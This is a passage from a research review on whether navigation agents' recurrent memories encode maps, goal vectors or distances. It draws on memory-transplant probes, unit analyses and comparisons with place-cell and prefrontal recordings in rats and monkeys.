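To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied an agent's final memory, after it had reached its goal, into a second agent trained to start from such memories. This second agent, the probe, made the same trip from start to goal with an SPL of 85.0, against 62.9 for the first agent.

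That 22-point gap overstates the value of the memory because the researchers dropped the episodes in which the first agent had failed. Over successful episodes alone, the first agent's SPL would be about 66. A fairer comparison is with probes that started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. Probes that started with the trained agent's memory beat both by 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start.

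A goal vector cannot explain these 13 points, because every probe receives the goal's coordinates and its own position at every step. The trained memory must have contained information about the building or the route.

Part of the gain came from leaving out detours. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them, averaging 101 steps, or about 8 m. The probes with the trained memory removed more than twice as much detour as the control probes. They also crossed ground the first agent had not covered. On trips where that agent had been inefficient, the probe's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the agent's path, and 0.55 m on the way back. These distances are one or two strides, so many of the shortcuts may have been cut corners rather than new routes through the building.

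The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the final memory, showing which spots within 2.5 m of the agent's path were free to walk on. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered together. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. If the predicted and true areas are the same size, they share about half of their area for trained agents and a little over a fifth for untrained ones.

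The decoder was a large neural network trained on many floor plans, so it supplied some of the knowledge. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to the first, as in a corridor. Such a decoder might be able to draw a floor plan from a memory of the path and the bumps along it, even if the agent had not built one. The overlap scores are therefore weaker evidence than the shorter trips that the agent has a map.

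Sensor copying cannot explain the results of another experiment, in which the probe's position and heading readings were set to zero. Using only the inherited memory and its own last action, the probe often completed trips of up to 5 m. It did better on the way back, when it could simply turn around and walk.

The agent's memory was incomplete. A decoder could use it to tell where the agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for a decoder given the memory of a different run, but it did worse on positions on detours. A memory that has dropped a detour can still hold the straight-line distance from the start, but not the distance walked. Losing detours fits poorly with the idea that agents track their distance from the start to avoid places they have already searched, because those places are often on detours.

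The agents also had trouble with goal distance. Wijmans and colleagues gave it to them directly for the last half metre because they did not learn to stop reliably without it, even though the goal's coordinates and the agent's position determine that distance exactly. A network can therefore learn enough about a building to shorten its routes and still fail to compute a precise distance to one point.

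### Ten collision units, and no clear map in sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues searched for single units that encode collisions, not distance. A linear decoder could tell from the agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last move had ended in a collision. They then refitted it as a sparse decoder and kept the ten units, out of 3,072, with the largest weights. These ten gave 96% accuracy. Their activity fell into four clusters: one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns.

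Collision units of this kind encode something the network computes, because no single sensor reading indicates a collision. The network has to compare the new position with the old one and detect that a forward move covered less ground than it should have. This shows that training can concentrate a computed quantity in a few units. However, collisions are a convenient case because they have only two values and the agent must react to them at once. The same search for goal distance could find many more units.

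The results for agents with a depth camera were inconclusive. The overlap score was slightly higher for untrained agents (42.9%) than for trained ones (40.1%), but a second measure, which gives free and blocked space equal weight, was higher for trained agents (61.8% versus 53.1%). The transplant experiment was not possible because these agents already navigate almost perfectly and a probe could hardly improve on them.

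Wijmans and colleagues suspect that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution, and that a camera makes an easier solution possible. They also suggest that sighted agents might store something sparser, such as a graph of connected places. Janny and colleagues report that their sighted robot agent uses its memory to hold parts of the scene's structure, so a camera does not rule out spatial memory. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* indirectly supports the idea that task difficulty matters. Recurrent agents with a limited view developed internal signals for reward, strategy and time that matched recordings from the rat hippocampus, a brain area important for navigation, while agents that could observe everything did not.

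Whenever a maze agent reached the goal, Jin and Jia moved it back to the start but left its GRU memory unchanged, and its later trips were much shorter. Random networks and networks without gates rarely improved this way. The agent could have remembered the route rather than the maze, and Jin and Jia warn that short paths do not prove an understanding of direction, distance or obstacles.

"Map" also has a stricter meaning in neuroscience, where the agent must be able to find its goal from any starting point without being told where that point is. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their blind agents, which are always told where they are, do not meet this standard. They make no claim about how the network stores the layout.

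### Spatial units in networks that never navigate

One reason for scepticism is that units can look spatial in networks that don't navigate. Luo and colleagues took images from 289 positions in a square arena in a virtual laboratory, facing 24 directions at each position. They passed the images through networks trained to recognise objects and through networks of the same design with random weights. None of these networks had a memory or had ever moved through an environment.

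Linear decoders fitted to 30% of the positions could predict the camera's position, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall at the rest. They beat both random guessing and always predicting the centre of the arena, even when the network's weights were random. A decodable distance can therefore come from the images alone, because nearby positions have similar views.

The researchers then sorted the units by criteria from neuroscience. Place cells are active in one part of a room, head-direction cells when the animal faces a certain way, and border cells along a wall. Many units met at least one of these criteria, and many responded to both place and direction. Removing the units that best fitted a cell type and refitting the decoder hardly changed its accuracy, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights lowered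 accuracy more, but the decoder could still recover spatial information from the rest.

The journal eLife published the paper in August 2024 together with its reviews. Its editors called the findings important and the evidence incomplete. The reviewers' objections to the work of Luo and colleagues were mostly about how far it applies to brains:

- The walls of the arena had distinctive patterns, so simple visual filters could have identified each position, and a plainer room might give a different result.
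- Place cells and head-direction cells in rodents continue to work in the dark, which a network that only processes images cannot explain.
- Grid cells, perhaps the best-known spatial cells after place cells, are missing from the analysis.
- The units were less sharply tuned than real cells. Many "border cells", for example, seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle.
- Decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is not surprising. To show that the tuned units are superfluous, the researchers would have to remove them from a network that navigates.

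Another reviewer thought the networks had in effect been trained on position. That objection is weaker, because the networks' weights stayed fixed and only the decoder learned positions.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had not proposed a model of the brain. They see their networks as a null hypothesis, a baseline that any claim about a special cell type should outperform. They also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely use linear decoders and that untrained networks gave similar results. They planned to blur the images to match a rat's eyesight and to vary the room.

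The reviewers are right that this baseline shows little about brains until someone compares it quantitatively with neural recordings. The warning applies more directly to navigation agents, which contain image networks like these. If a unit in an ObjectNav agent tracks the distance to a chair, it may simply be responding to how large the chair looks. Researchers can run the missing experiment on an agent by silencing a unit while the agent navigates. They can also blank the camera and check whether the unit still tracks distance. If it does, the recurrent memory must be contributing.

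### Separate signals for start and target in monkeys

Animal researchers also ask whether a single cell encodes distance from the start or distance to the goal. Noel, Balzani and colleagues (2022), in *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices*, recorded neurons while three monkeys steered through a virtual plain with a joystick. A target appeared for 0.3 seconds, 1 to 4 m away and up to 40 degrees to either side. The monkey earned juice if it stopped close enough to where the target had been. It had to work out its progress from the motion of the ground, much as a blind agent that isn't given its position has to work out its progress from its own movement.

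On straight paths, distance from the start and distance to the goal are negatively correlated. Varying the target's distance weakens this correlation but does not remove it. For targets spread evenly between 1 m and 4 m, the correlation over equally spaced points on these paths is about -0.62, compared with -1 for a target at a fixed distance.

Noel and colleagues handled the rest with a statistical model that predicts a neuron's spikes from 17 quantities at once. Besides the two distances and the matching angles, these include speed, acceleration, eye position and the moments when the monkey starts and stops. A neuron counts as encoding a quantity only if that quantity helps to explain its firing after the others are taken into account. Eye position matters because the monkeys tended to keep looking at where the target had vanished, so a neuron that tracks eye position could easily be mistaken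 for one that tracks the target.

One neuron fired about 1 m from the start, regardless of how far away the target was. Another fired about 0.3 m from the target, regardless of the distance from the start. A third, which responded to stopping, served as a control. This control looked like the target-tuned neuron when the researchers plotted activity against distance from the start, and the difference became visible only when they plotted it against distance to the target.

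In the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, between 31% and 58% of neurons were tuned to each of the two distances and two angles. Most neurons there responded to several quantities. The preferred distances covered the whole range the monkeys travelled, but differed between areas. In parietal area 7a, about half the neurons tuned to target distance preferred targets within about 0.3 m, while the prefrontal neurons mostly preferred targets 2 m to 4 m away.

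These neurons cannot be responding to a current view of the target, because it had vanished. They fit the goal-vector interpretation best, but the experiment cannot show that the monkeys used them to steer, because the researchers only recorded the cells. Their model predicted a small part of the firing, with an average score of 0.072, where 1 is perfect. Such scores are common for single neurons, which fire irregularly.

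### Place cells that point toward the goal

A rat or monkey that heads straight for its goal rarely faces away from it, so a neuron tuned to the goal's direction may go unnoticed or be mistaken for something else. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, avoided this problem with a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms that can rise and sink. A rat waits on one platform until two neighbouring ones rise, then chooses one. While it waits, it looks around in all directions, so the researchers could measure a cell's firing at every heading in each spot.

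Of 456 place cells in five rats, 142 (31%) fired most when the rat had a particular heading relative to one point in the room. Ormond and O'Keefe call this point a convergence sink, because arrows showing the cell's preferred headings at different places converge on it. They counted a cell only if its tuning was stronger than in 95% of 1,000 shuffled versions of its data. The sinks were scattered around the room but clustered near the goal in four of the five rats. In 81 of the 142 cells, firing depended on both the distance and the direction to the sink, which is enough information to calculate where the sink is.

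The researchers then moved the goal within the same maze. Most cells with a sink near the old goal lost it, and other cells gained one near the new goal. The sink moved toward the new goal in 64% of the 28 cells that kept one throughout. The places where these cells fired hardly shifted. One population of cells thus carried both a fairly stable code for the rat's position and a directional code that depended on the goal, which fits both the map and goal-vector readings.

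The cells also fired less in the goal's direction in the seconds before a wrong choice, even before the rat could know which platforms would rise. This links the signal to behaviour, but a distracted rat may have been looking elsewhere, and Ormond and O'Keefe report that the rats faced away from the goal more often before wrong choices. When the same rats foraged for scattered food, only 13% of the place cells had a sink, and the sinks no longer clustered near the maze's goal.

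### What agent studies could copy

Each of these experiments has a feature that would be easier to build into a simulator than into a laboratory.

| Animal experiment | Version for an agent | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Target distance changes from trial to trial | Vary the start-to-goal distance D | Start distance from goal distance |
| Target disappears after 0.3 s | Give the goal reading only at the first step | Sensor copy from memory |
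| Model includes stopping, speed and eye position | Include elapsed time, D, speed and the last action | Distance from quantities that change with it |
| Rat looks in all directions on every platform | Turn the agent in a full circle at each spot | Distance from direction |
| Goal moves within one maze | Same house and same path, with a different goal | Goal vector from map |

The second row needs care because an agent that received a live goal reading throughout training never had to learn path integration. Researchers could train a second agent that receives the goal only once, then compare its units with those of the first. The last row works only if the agent knows about the new goal, so the researchers would also have to change its sensor reading.

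*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) found that agents with separate modules for estimating their state, judging its value and choosing actions learned faster and coped better with new conditions than less specialised agents. The modular agents' behaviour also resembled that of macaques. In *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025), people navigated a new 8 by 8 grid on every trial, moving by choosing either a direction or a neighbouring object to go to. They chose directions on 74% of steps in the open grid, but chose objects more often near the goal and familiar landmarks. Agents trained on an equivalent task used a similar mix, and some of their units specialised in directions and others in moves between neighbouring places. A single agent can therefore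 contain both kinds of unit, so finding a vector unit is little evidence of whether the agent also has something like a map.

The comparison with animals has limits. A rat in the honeycomb maze has learned the layout over days of training, while a PointNav agent starts each episode in an unfamiliar building with an empty memory. The agent must therefore hold any information about the layout in its current activity, whereas the rat can store it in the connections between its neurons. "Tuned to distance" may also mean different things in the two, because many of the monkeys' neurons had a preferred distance, while a GRU unit's activation can pass through zero and rise or fall steadily over the whole range.

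Researchers have access to all 512 units of an agent, so they can test whether the other units make up for a missing one. In the monkeys, they recorded only about 4,250 neurons. They can also repeat an agent's episode exactly with one value changed, which is impossible with a monkey. A unit's resemblance to animal cells adds little evidence that it encodes distance, because similar cells turn up easily in random networks.

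### What kind of units are 406 and 311?

Unit 406, the top goal unit in the iSEE study, also ranked 11th for start distance, so it must be one of the six shared units whose removal severely impaired the PointNav agent. This suggests that the agent uses this group of units to steer or stop, although it does not isolate unit 406's contribution. The evidence is consistent with unit 406 copying the sensor reading, because the goal distance disappeared from the agent's memory once noise replaced that reading.

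A unit that copies the goal reading is part of a goal vector if it helps the agent steer, but nothing yet shows that the agent maintains this vector itself. Freezing the goal reading mid-episode would help test this, though it would not provide evidence of a map. If unit 406 kept changing as the agent approached the goal, its memory would be tracking progress, but if it settled at a constant value, it would be a copy of the reading.

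Unit 311, the top start unit, fits none of the three interpretations. No sensor gives the PointNav agent its distance from the start, so the unit cannot be copying that distance from an input. A vector back to the start would be useful to an agent that has to return, as the ants do, but this agent never has to. A map centred on the start would need the agent's displacement from it, which changes whenever the agent moves, but the unit's activity hardly changes.

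The rest of the memory is a better place to look for start distance, because decoders found it there. But a map or a home vector built from the agent's own movements should survive the loss of the goal reading, and the decoded start distance did not. This fits the earlier suggestion that decoders calculate it from goal readings. A fairer search would use a task in which the start matters, so that a start unit would be useful to the agent. The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues often return to the point where they began, and the researchers suggest that the agents' code for position relative to the start may help explain why.

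The transplant experiment, which was impossible with sighted agents that performed better, could also be run on the iSEE agent. Its SPL was 0.712, so a probe that began with its memory could still improve. The controls would be a probe with an empty memory and one with the memory of an untrained agent. However, iTHOR's single rooms are a poor setting for the test because a probe with a camera can see much of the layout. The memory could contribute more in buildings with several rooms, or if the probe had no camera.
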